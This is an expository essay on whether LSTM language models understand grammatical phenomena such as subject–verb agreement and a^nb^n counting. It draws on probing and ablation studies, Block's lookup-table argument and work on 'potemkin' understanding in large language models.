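# When does a neural language model understand a linguistic phenomenon? Evidence from the internal states of LSTM networks

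## LSTM language models and two criteria for understanding

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text, given the words so far. A neural language model does this with an artificial neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers tuned on text. Its builders put no rules of grammar into it, but such networks still tend to assign higher probabilities to grammatical continuations than to ungrammatical ones. Whether a network that does so understands the grammar involved is a question for both linguistics and philosophy. Between 2016 and 2021, a number of computational linguists studied this question experimentally, mainly using long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). They tested whether the networks' predictions respected particular regularities of grammar, then examined and altered the numbers inside the networks to find out how they made those predictions.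 Their results bear on an older dispute over whether understanding depends only on what a system does or also on how it does it.

### Predicting the next word

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook of the field, ask what might follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". "Blue" and "clear" are good guesses, "refrigerator" is a bad one. A language model puts numbers on such expectations. For any beginning, it outputs one probability for every word in its vocabulary, and these add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities of successive words, each given the words before it, yields the probability of a whole sentence:

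$$P(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

Training needs only ordinary text. At each position, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that actually came next. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of the connections between its parts) to lower the average loss. No step in this procedure refers explicitly to subjects, verbs or plurals. If a network learns to assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is" after "the keys to the cabinet", it does so because that difference, or something that produces it as a side effect, improved its predictions.

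The usual score for a language model is its perplexity on a text of $N$ words that it did not see in training:

$$\text{perplexity}(w_1 \dots w_N) = P(w_1 \dots w_N)^{-1/N}$$

Lower perplexity is better. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the measure with a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3 on any text, as if it were choosing among three equally likely words at every step. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". On newspaper text, a model that used only the frequencies of single words had a perplexity of 962, and one that also used the two preceding words had a perplexity of 109. Perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies.

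### How an LSTM stores information

A recurrent network reads one word at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each word to the next. The hidden state can in principle hold information from the start of the text, but in practice it mostly reflects the last few words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "The flights the airline was canceling were full". Predicting "was" right after "airline" is easy, but to predict "were", the network must retain the plural "flights" across four words, including the singular noun "airline", which is closer to the verb.

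Simple recurrent networks do badly at this for two reasons. First, they use the same numbers to predict the next word and to store information needed for later words. Second, training sends the error signal backwards through the sentence by repeated multiplication, which often shrinks it to almost nothing before it reaches the early words, leaving the network with almost no correction for having lost the subject.

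Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997. It gives each unit, meaning one numbered component of a layer, a separate memory called the cell state, and controls that memory with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies whatever passes through it. The original design had an input gate and an output gate; Gers and colleagues added the forget gate in 2000, according to the survey *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023). With all three in place, a layer performs these steps at each word:

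$$f_t = \sigma(U_f h_{t-1} + W_f x_t)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + W_i x_t)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(U_o h_{t-1} + W_o x_t)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(U_g h_{t-1} + W_g x_t)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of numbers that represents the current word, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous word, and the $U$s and $W$s are weights learned in training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists element by element. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell value is kept. The candidate $g_t$ is the new value, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell's content appears in the hidden state, and only the hidden state is passed to the next layer or the final prediction.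 *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that the cell value stays the same as long as the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0.

A single unit can illustrate why this is useful. Suppose a network reads a headline beginning "Boy near cars", where the next word should be "greets" and not "greet". Suppose also that one of its units stores a positive value for a singular subject and a negative value for a plural one, and that the unit's cell holds 0.40 left over from earlier text. The values below are invented, but they follow the equations.

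| Word read | Forget gate $f$ | Input gate $i$ | Candidate $g$ | Cell state $c$ | Output gate $o$ | Hidden state $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| near | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| cars | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.90 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

At "boy" the unit clears nearly all its old content (0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02) and writes the new value (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855), for a total of about 0.88. At "near" it keeps nearly all of this value and adds almost nothing. At "cars" the candidate is strongly negative because the noun is plural, but the input gate is almost shut, so the cell barely changes. The output gate opens here, just before the verb, and the stored value affects the prediction. If the unit connects to "greets" with weight 2 and to "greet" with weight −2, and the rest of the network favours neither form, the singular verb is about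 13 times as probable as the plural.

If the gates had taken the same values at "cars" as at "boy", the cell would have ended at −0.81 and the network would have preferred "greet". The correct prediction therefore depends on the gates treating the two nouns differently. Since both words are nouns, the difference has to come from what the network has recorded about the sentence so far. That record might be an analysis of the phrase structure, with "near cars" marked as part of the subject, or it might equally be a crude record that a noun has already appeared. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) describes this kind of gate pattern as a way for one unit to carry a subject's number past an intervening noun, and reports a search for it in a trained network.

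### The network that most of the studies share

The network they examined came from *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* by Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), who trained and published LSTM language models for English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian. Several other groups later studied the same models, according to *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* by Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020). This makes findings easier to compare, since a unit with a given number in one paper is the same unit in the next. It also means that when papers agree, their evidence often comes from a single trained network.

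The English network turns each word into a list of 650 numbers, passes the list through two LSTM layers of 650 units each, and ends in an output layer with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Units 1 to 650 make up the lower layer, and units 651 to 1,300 make up the upper one. At any moment, the network therefore retains only 1,300 cell values and 1,300 hidden values from a sentence. For the training text, Gulordava and colleagues took 90 million tokens (words and punctuation marks) from the English Wikipedia, shuffled the sentences, kept one ninth for validation, and replaced every word outside the 50,000 most frequent with a single symbol for unknown words. Because the sentences were shuffled, retaining information from one sentence to the next could do little to improve the network's predictions.

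The five best English LSTMs averaged a perplexity of 52.1. A conventional statistical model of five-word sequences scored 168.9, and an LSTM limited to five tokens at a time scored 71.6, so some of the gain came from longer memory. None of the models had special training on grammar.

Millière (2024) notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* that transformers have since replaced LSTMs in virtually all leading language models. Transformers let each word draw directly on all earlier words, instead of on a memory passed from step to step. Researchers still have reason to study LSTMs. An LSTM takes in a sentence one word at a time, as people do, which led Lakretz and colleagues to compare it to an animal model in biology. Also, 1,300 units are few enough to examine one by one.

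### Minimal pairs, probes, ablations and interventions

Perplexity is an average over all the words of a text, so it is a poor measure of how well a network has learned any one regularity. The long-distance constructions that Gulordava and colleagues collected are rare. They roughly estimate that these constructions appear in 0.8% of sentences in Hebrew, the language where they are most common. A network could get every one of them wrong and its perplexity would hardly change. Researchers have therefore used narrower methods.

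A **minimal pair** is a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ in only one respect, such as "The boy near the cars greets the guy" and "The boy near the cars greet the guy". The experimenter feeds the network the shared beginning and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to the correct verb form.

This is a forced choice between two words, and the network might well have produced a different continuation if it had been generating text freely. In the meaningless but grammatical sentences that Gulordava and colleagues built for their tests, neither candidate was ever the network's most probable word. Researchers working with newer models can instead ask a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical. Millière reports that such questions are unreliable, because a yes-or-no answer also requires knowing what "grammatical" means. Dentella and colleagues found that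 the language model GPT-3 answered them poorly, but when Hu and colleagues tested models on the same sentences in minimal pairs, performance was at or near ceiling for most of the phenomena. Dentella and colleagues object that comparing two probabilities is not equivalent to a speaker's absolute judgement of grammaticality. They are right, but the comparison is a better test of whether a model is sensitive to the one feature that varies between the sentences.

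A **probe**, or diagnostic classifier, is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether the subject is singular, from a network's internal states. If it succeeds on new sentences, the states carry information about the property, but this does not show that the network uses that information. Millière describes work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed information about particular linguistic features from a network's states and found that easily decoded information did not always matter much to its predictions. A powerful probe may also have learned the property on its own from its labelled examples. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed also training the same probe on scrambled labels and crediting the original result only to the extent that the probe does much worse on the scrambled labels.

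**Ablation** means setting a unit's activity to zero to see what the network can no longer do. In the headline example, zeroing the unit removes the 13-to-1 preference for "greets", so the choice of verb depends on the other units. An **intervention** is any deliberate change to an internal state made to see how the output changes, and ablation is its least precise form. A more precise intervention would change the cell value after "cars" from 0.83 to −0.83. If the network then prefers "greet", the value affected the choice of verb, which a probe alone could not show.

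### Two criteria

The experiments concern particular phenomena, such as subject–verb agreement. In English, a present-tense verb takes one form with a singular subject and another with a plural subject. Understanding agreement here means having command of this regularity, as competent speakers do whether or not they can explain it. Understanding a sentence is different because it includes grasping who is supposed to have done what to whom. Understanding a language involves a great many phenomena, as well as the meanings of words and how people use them.

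Understanding agreement and understanding a sentence can occur separately. A reader can understand "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" despite its agreement error. The Gulordava paper, whose title alludes to Chomsky's "colorless green ideas", includes tests on similar nonsense sentences, in which the verb must still agree with its subject although there is almost nothing to understand. Showing that an LSTM does or does not understand agreement therefore doesn't settle whether it understands what it reads.

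For a single phenomenon, then, there are two standards that one might apply.

The *behavioural criterion* counts a model as understanding a phenomenon if its outputs respect the phenomenon across suitable tests. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", an example from Gulordava and colleagues, a network could produce the plural verb merely because dogs, rather than neighbourhoods, bark. The rule "copy the number of the first noun" also gives the right answer on many sentences. A suitable set of tests includes sentences on which such shortcuts would fail.

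The *representational criterion* counts a model as understanding a phenomenon only if suitable internal states represent it and help to produce the outputs. Millière, drawing on the philosophers Nicholas Shea and Jacqueline Harding, sets three conditions for a pattern of activity to represent a feature. First, the pattern must carry information about the feature, which a successful probe suggests. Second, the system must use that information for the task, which can be tested by removing the information and checking whether performance drops. Third, it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the feature. For example, a network might store "singular" for a plural subject and pick the wrong verb. If moving the stored value towards "plural" corrects the verb, it makes sense to say that the state misrepresented the subject.

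### Evidence and constitution

Arguments over these criteria tend to confuse the question of whether correct outputs are evidence that a model understands with the question of whether its understanding consists in producing them. A high temperature is evidence of an infection, and a doctor who then finds no infection withdraws the diagnosis. But a fever is more or less just a high temperature, so no later discovery could show that the patient had no fever.

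Gulordava and colleagues tentatively conclude from the networks' success on agreement that they "can construct abstract grammatical representations of their input". This inference from behaviour to internal representations could be mistaken. Lakretz and colleagues complain that the debate had mostly rested on such indirect inferences, with the network treated as a black box, so they examined its internal states. If they had found only shortcuts, someone who holds the representational criterion would have had to withdraw the claim that the network understands agreement, but someone who holds the behavioural criterion would not, provided that the outputs were correct in all cases.

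That proviso gives the second person a reason to study the network's internal states too. A test set is finite, so even under the behavioural criterion a high score is only evidence about how the network will handle untested sentences. Knowing the mechanism helps to predict this. The two camps can therefore run the same experiments and accept the same results for a long time. They disagree only about a system that gives correct outputs on every suitable test but has the wrong kind of internal states.

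For a given phenomenon and network, an investigation can come out in four ways.

| | Suitable internal state found | No suitable internal state found |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs right** | Both criteria count this as understanding | Behavioural criterion met; representational criterion not shown to be met |
| **Outputs wrong** | Behavioural criterion not met; on the representational criterion, it depends on whether the state helps to produce outputs | Behavioural criterion not met; no support from the representational criterion |

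The table simplifies the results. Accuracy is a percentage, and a network can be right on short sentences and wrong on long ones, so the same network may belong in different cells for different constructions.

Cases where a network has a suitable state but gives wrong outputs need particular care. The state may have no effect on the output, in which case the network meets the representational criterion no better than the behavioural one. Or the state may work as it should on most sentences but be overridden on some by an opposing process in the network. Millière considers such cases the closest that networks come to the linguist's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of the grammar, and performance, the use of that knowledge under distraction and with limited memory. He also takes up Cameron Buckner's warning against a double standard that treats people's mistakes as mere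 performance errors but every mistake by a machine as proof that it lacks the competence.

The right-hand column depends on failing to find something, which is weak evidence that it is absent. A simple probe can miss information that the network stores in a complicated form. Zeroing one unit at a time can miss a function that many units share, since losing any one of them may change very little. A "not found" is more persuasive when the experimenter knows the whole mechanism and can see that no part of it represents the state in question. This is easy for a machine that someone has designed on paper, but very hard for a trained network of 1,300 units.

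## A machine that answers from a lookup table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine designed on paper, so there is no doubt about its mechanism. Block uses it as a counterexample to the view that behaving intelligently is all there is to being intelligent. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people. That is a much larger matter than subject–verb agreement, but his argument applies to both. The machine's outputs are right, and the only objection is to how it produces them.

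### Block's argument

Block first makes the behaviourist's position as defensible as he can. In Alan Turing's test, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Block does not want the verdict to rest on a judge, because people are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore supposes, for the sake of argument, that there is an agreed way to tell whether a reply is sensible. The view he attacks defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". Someone who is paralysed or playing dumb still has this capacity, but a program that can answer only the questions it happens to receive does not.

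Nobody can type more than a certain number of characters in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers lists all those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. A version that needs less storage uses a branching tree, with a single reply to each remark the interrogator might make at that point.

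The argument then runs as follows:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine with such a table is possible, at least in the sense that its description contains no contradiction.
3. The machine would have the capacity, since its table covers every conversation that could take place within the hour.
4. The machine would not be intelligent, since all it does is match strings and copy out what it finds.

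So intelligence is not the same as this capacity, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. Block calls this conclusion psychologism.

Block's argument depends mainly on the claim that the machine is not intelligent. He says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that conversation. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Jones plays brilliantly on both boards, but his play is no evidence of his own ability. Block says that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, not one borrowed from the people who built it, much as children do although their parents brought them up. An LSTM at least does not borrow its answers the way Jones borrows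 his moves, since nobody wrote down its choices of verb.

In a footnote, however, Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had come into existence by cosmic accident, without any clever programmers. The defect is therefore that its processing is so elementary. Block admits that he cannot say what richer processing would consist in, but thinks he doesn't need to, because one could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better definition. He rules out only that intelligent behaviour could come from a mechanism like this one, and would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. John Searle goes much further in his Chinese Room argument, concluding that no manipulation of symbols amounts to understanding.

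The same construction works for grammar. A table could list every possible beginning of an English sentence, up to twenty words, with the correct verb form next to it. By the behavioural criterion, this table understands agreement, provided that the tests keep to that length. The representational criterion is harder to apply. The entry for "the boy near the cars" carries information about the subject's number, determines the verb, and could be wrong, so it arguably meets Millière's three conditions for representation. But it has no connection to the entry for "the girl near the cars", so someone could change one without changing the other. The representational criterion therefore excludes the table only if it requires an internal state that many sentences share, as all sentences with singular subjects would share the positive cell value in the headline example.

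A table also fails on any sentence longer than its longest entry, and English has no longest sentence. Block considers the equivalent objection about conversations of unlimited length, and replies that people cannot go on forever either, because they die. A behaviourist cannot answer that people could go on if they had unlimited memory and never got bored, because that is a claim about their internal mechanisms.

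### Could such a table exist?

Block roughly counts the possible conversations, starting from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows longer remarks and calculates a tree with about 10^17,500 nodes.

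Block answers that the table only has to be conceivable. The view he attacks is about what intelligence is, and a conceivable exception is enough to refute such a claim. He adds, less convincingly, that the table might be physically possible, because physics does not rule out a region where matter is infinitely divisible and a tape of any length fits inside a head.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that the machine is conceivable but argues that good conversation is still overwhelming evidence against a table. He begins with sampling. Suppose a tester draws $k$ conversational openings at random from all the possible ones, and a system handles more than three quarters of them sensibly. The probability that a system able to handle less than half of all openings would do so well by luck is below

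$$e^{-k/16}$$

The chance is about 1 in 500 for 100 openings and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. The tester can therefore infer from a modest sample that the system would handle a large share of the untested openings.

A table that covers a fixed share of all possible conversations has to grow exponentially with their length. Shieber estimates, very generously, that the universe could hold 10^200 bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of possible passages of about 670 characters, or 140 words, already matches that figure. Less than a minute of talk would therefore be enough to expose a machine that relied on memorised replies. If the estimate of storage were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the test would still need only about 800 words. Shieber adds that, according to work on quantum gravity, a region's surface area limits the information it can hold,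 however finely matter divides, so Block's tape could not fit inside a head.

Block had already discussed a similar proposal, which he credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, to define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion. Block replies that avoiding the explosion is a condition on internal processing, so the proposal concedes his point. He seems right, and Shieber does not really dispute it. Shieber claims that behaviour can show whether a system meets the condition. Block's argument is about what intelligence consists in and Shieber's is about evidence for it, so they can both be correct.

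Shieber's argument also has limits that matter for tests of grammar. It rules out complete lookup tables but does little to rule out other poor mechanisms, and he does not claim to have shown that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. The argument depends on how the tester chooses the questions. If they all come from topics someone prepared the system for, a good score does not show how well it would do on others.

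### Doubts about the verdict

McDermott questions whether the table is as stupid as it looks. He thinks people ask whether the trivial search program could be intelligent, when they should consider the program and its table together. He also describes filling the table by taking a program that accurately models a person's mind, limiting it to an hour's conversation, and automatically computing its reply to every possible series of remarks. McDermott argues that the resulting table is an "optimized" version of the original program, so anyone willing to credit the original with beliefs should credit the table with them too. He agrees with Block about a table filled in by human scriptwriters, which he regards as a delayed transmission of their thoughts.

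This weakens the verdict, but I don't think it overturns it. If the answers were worked out in advance, the machine does not work them out when it replies. Similarly, someone who looks up a logarithm in a printed table is not calculating it, even though calculations produced the table. In his remark about the cosmic accident, Block also objects to what the machine does when it replies, wherever its table came from. McDermott himself concludes only that nobody can dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table is intelligent.

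*Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If so, the table is not an example of the right behaviour produced by the wrong mechanism.

The argument about agreement depends less on intuitions about toasters. Suppose an engineer runs an excellent network on every possible sentence beginning and records the verb it chooses each time in a table. The network may have had one state for all singular subjects, but the table has only a separate entry for each beginning, whatever we call it.

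### Tables, counts and weights

The English network that Gulordava and colleagues trained has a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The number of different strings of twenty words is therefore

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

The network needs 50,000 × 650 weights, or 32.5 million, to represent the words. The output layer needs another 32.5 million, and the two LSTM layers have about 6.8 million between them. That makes roughly 72 million weights, or one for every 10^86 strings. Nearly all those strings are gibberish, but even with Miller's 10^30 grammatical sentences there are more than 10^22 for each weight. The network therefore cannot contain a table of sentences. It has to compress them by using the same weights for an enormous number of different strings.

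Rules of grammar are a compact way to cover a great many sentences, but much cruder methods are compact too, so the network has not necessarily found the rules. An n-gram model counts how often each sequence of $n$ words occurs in a text and predicts the next word from the previous $n-1$ words. The training text here had about 80 million tokens, so a five-gram model would store at most about 80 million different five-word sequences, which is close to the number of weights in the LSTM. With methods for estimating the probability of unseen sequences, such a model can also assign a probability to each of the 10^94 strings.

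A compressed model that uses only the last four words cannot track a distant subject. After "The keys to the old wooden cabinet", it has only "the old wooden cabinet", which doesn't favour "are" over "is". If it gets such a sentence right, that is due to luck or some association between the words. Compression therefore rules out Block's lookup table, but it doesn't show that the network uses grammatical structure.

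The network is too small to store all possible sentences, but it might store some of those in its training text. This is one reason to test it on nonsense that nobody is likely to have written. Much larger transformers raise the same issue. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that these models memorise some passages word for word, but that they also produce text absent from their training data and have a limited capacity for memorisation. They are therefore not literally machines of Block's type. A more careful sceptic can still suspect that they succeed only on cases similar to those in training, or that they are huge n-gram models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe this last view in order to reject it.

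### Short tests for people and for models

A teacher can find out whether a pupil understands something by asking a few questions, although the pupil could in principle misunderstand it in countless ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people and why it may not work for a language model. People's misunderstandings are few and systematic. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two examples reveal the mistake.

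To make this precise, they take the set $X$ of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation is a function $f$ that labels each string valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct one. $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone set* is a minimal set of strings $S$ such that

$$\text{if } f \in F_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

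No person who labels all of $S$ correctly misunderstands the concept. This guarantee covers only interpretations in $F_h$. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, a model may pass the same test and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of legend.

A faulty version of Block's machine would be an extreme case. Its entries are independent, so an error in one is no sign of an error in another, and a short test would almost certainly miss a given error. Linguists who test agreement on a few well-chosen sentences rely on knowing which mistakes speakers make, but they don't know which mistakes a new kind of network makes.

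Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven large language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models then had to use each concept to classify examples, generate an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. Some of the poems for classification came from competitions held after the models' training data ended. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and behavioural scientists labelled posts from an online forum for psychological biases.

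The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, their failure rates were as follows:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

The reported rate for classification is double the share of wrong answers, because the researchers scaled it so that 1 corresponds to guessing. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, supplied a word that did not fit it, and then correctly judged that the word did not rhyme. In a separate test, the researchers had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then classify what they had produced. Inconsistency, also scaled so that 1 corresponds to guessing, ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

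How much this proves depends on whether a definition is a keystone for people. Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one. Mancoridis and colleagues raise a similar worry about a student who can state the quadratic formula but has never applied it. They therefore added correct classifications to the keystone, but this made the models only modestly more likely to answer ten further questions correctly. That standard is demanding, since a model with a 90% chance of getting each question right would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

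They also consider whether the tasks were simply too hard, and respond with examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept would not make. Their judgement is plausible for the rhyme, but less so for spotting a bias in a stranger's forum post. Since $F_h$ is by definition a set of human interpretations, supporting the claim requires comparing the models with people who took the same tests, rather than selecting striking errors.

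Some of the failures may also be of performance rather than competence. A model that misses a rhyme and then identifies the mistake may interpret rhyme correctly but have trouble writing to a constraint. The models in the study are also old, so its rates are not a guide to current systems.

None of these objections affects the logic of the keystone set. A short test is informative only if we know which errors are likely, and we can't learn that about a neural network from experience with people. We can learn some of it by testing more varied sentences, and more by examining the network's mechanism.

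## Counting with a single memory cell

When the correct rule is simple enough to write down in full, it is easier to see what we can learn from a network's mechanism beyond its test score. The artificial language $a^nb^n$ has such a rule. Its strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, so ab, aabb and aaabbb belong to it, while aab and abab do not.

This rule is simple, but no device with a fixed number of internal states can follow it for every $n$. Suppose a device has 100 states and can read from 1 to 101 a's. At least two of those counts, say 40 and 70, must leave it in the same state. If it accepts 40 b's after 40 a's, it therefore also wrongly accepts 40 b's after 70 a's. Following the rule for every $n$ requires a memory that can keep growing, and the simplest such memory is a counter. Nested clauses place a similar demand on memory in natural languages.

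### An exact counter and a leaky one

The cell state of one LSTM unit can serve as the counter. With the forget gate at 1, the cell keeps its current value, and with the input gate at 1, it adds each new value in full. The candidate value is +1 for an a and −1 for a b, so the cell counts up with each a and down with each b. The network accepts the string if the cell ends at zero. Another unit has to check that no a follows a b, since abab also ends at zero.

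Now set the forget gate to 0.99. This is a realistic fault, because a gate is the output of a function that approaches 1 without ever reaching it. Such a cell will rarely end at exactly zero, so let the network accept any final value within 0.5 of zero. On the string aaabbb, the two cells hold these values:

| Letter read | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
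| Forget gate 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 2.97 | 1.94 | 0.92 | −0.09 |

The second cell loses 1% of its content at every step. After $n$ a's it holds $1 + f + f^2 + \dots + f^{n-1}$, where $f$ is the forget gate. The $n$ b's then shrink that amount by a factor of $f^n$ and subtract the same sum again, which leaves

$$c = -\frac{(1-f^n)^2}{1-f} \approx -(1-f)\,n^2$$

The error therefore grows roughly with the square of the length. At $n=3$ it is too small to matter, but it passes 0.5 between $n=7$ and $n=8$:

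| String | Final value at $f = 0.99$ | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^7b^7$ | −0.46 | accept | accept |
| $a^7b^6$ | 0.54 | reject | reject |
| $a^8b^8$ | −0.60 | reject | accept |
| $a^8b^7$ | 0.41 | accept | reject |

There are 49 strings with one to seven a's followed by one to seven b's. The leaky cell, the exact counter and a lookup table with 49 entries give the same answer on each string, so no test limited to seven of each letter can distinguish them.

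Reading the gate's value reveals when the cell will miscount. With a gate of 0.99, the formula gives the first failure at $n=8$, where the cell's count runs low enough that it starts to accept strings with one b too few. Longer tests would also expose the fault, but a perfect score up to $n=7$ doesn't indicate how much longer they need to be. With a gate of 0.9999, the cell answers correctly on all 4,900 strings with up to 70 of each letter and first fails at $n=71$.

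This cell is a simplified illustration. A trained network can have several gates slightly off at once, add and subtract slightly wrong amounts, and spread the count over more than one unit.

### Trained networks count, but not exactly

Older proofs that recurrent networks can compute anything a computer can compute assume infinitely precise numbers and unlimited time. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, worked out what these networks can compute when numbers have limited precision and the network takes one step per symbol. A simple recurrent network squeezes its whole state into the range from −1 to 1 at every step, so it cannot hold a count that keeps growing. The GRU, a gated network simpler than the LSTM, has the same limit because it blends old and new content in proportions that add up to 1. An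 LSTM can count because it adds to its cell state without squeezing it. To do so, it only has to push its gates towards 0 or 1, which is easier to learn and maintain than holding them at an exact value in between.

To see whether training finds this solution, Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units each to accept or reject strings. The training examples had $n$ up to 100 and included strings with unequal counts. The LSTM classified strings correctly up to $n=256$. Beyond that, it rejected $a^nb^n$ and accepted $a^nb^{n+1}$. The GRU already accepted strings with an extra b for $n$ above 38, well within the training range. The researchers also plotted the LSTM's cell values over a string of 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's. The counting was clearly visible, although the network misclassified the string.

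They attribute the errors to gates that do not quite reach their limits. For example, a cell might go up by 0.99 for each a but down by only 0.98 for each b. The surplus of 0.01 per pair would add up, so on a long enough string the cell would need an extra b to get back to zero. This fits the kind of error they found.

Weiss and colleagues also tested the LSTM on 1,000 random strings, with up to about 200 of each letter and counts that were equal or differed by a few. It scored 100%. By most standards this is a demanding test, since most of the strings are near misses and the longest are twice the length of the training strings, but none were long enough to make the network fail.

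LSTMs had done well on such languages much earlier. In *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, Gers and Schmidhuber reported that, as far as they knew, LSTMs were the first recurrent networks to learn $a^nb^nc^n$, in which three letters must occur equally often. In *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found two counters inside networks trained on that language. One typically went up with each a and down with each b, and the other did the same for b's and c's. The steps up were slightly smaller than the steps down, and the networks used this imbalance to detect when the counts matched.

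*Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) lists the lengths that many such experiments reached, and the figures below for Gers and Schmidhuber (2001) come from it. The last row comes from a 2024 experiment described in the next part.

| Experiment | Language | Largest $n$ in training | Correct up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gers and Schmidhuber | $a^nb^n$ | 30 | 1,000 |
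| Gers and Schmidhuber | $a^nb^nc^n$ | 40 | 500 |
| Gers and colleagues, ordinary training | $a^nb^nc^n$ | 10 | 52 at best, 28 on average |
| Gers and colleagues, Kalman filter | $a^nb^nc^n$ | 10 | 10,000 in one run |
| Weiss and colleagues | $a^nb^n$ | 100 | 256 |
| Weiss and colleagues | $a^nb^nc^n$ | 50 | 100 |
| Lan and colleagues, 2024 | $a^nb^n$ | 21 | 72 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tasks differed. Gers and Schmidhuber showed the network every letter that could legally come next, Weiss and colleagues showed it wrong strings as well as right ones, and the 2024 networks were given only correct strings, one letter at a time. Some of the figures, including the 10,000, are also just the longest lengths tested, not points where the network failed.

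In one case described in the survey, LSTMs trained on balanced brackets did well on strings of up to 100 symbols, twice the length of their training strings, and were taken to have learned the language. El-Naggar and colleagues then tested longer strings and found wrong predictions at lengths under 1,000. Rounding in the computer does not explain such failures. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million, and Lan and colleagues point out that even 16-bit numbers can hold much larger values than the low hundreds where networks often go wrong.

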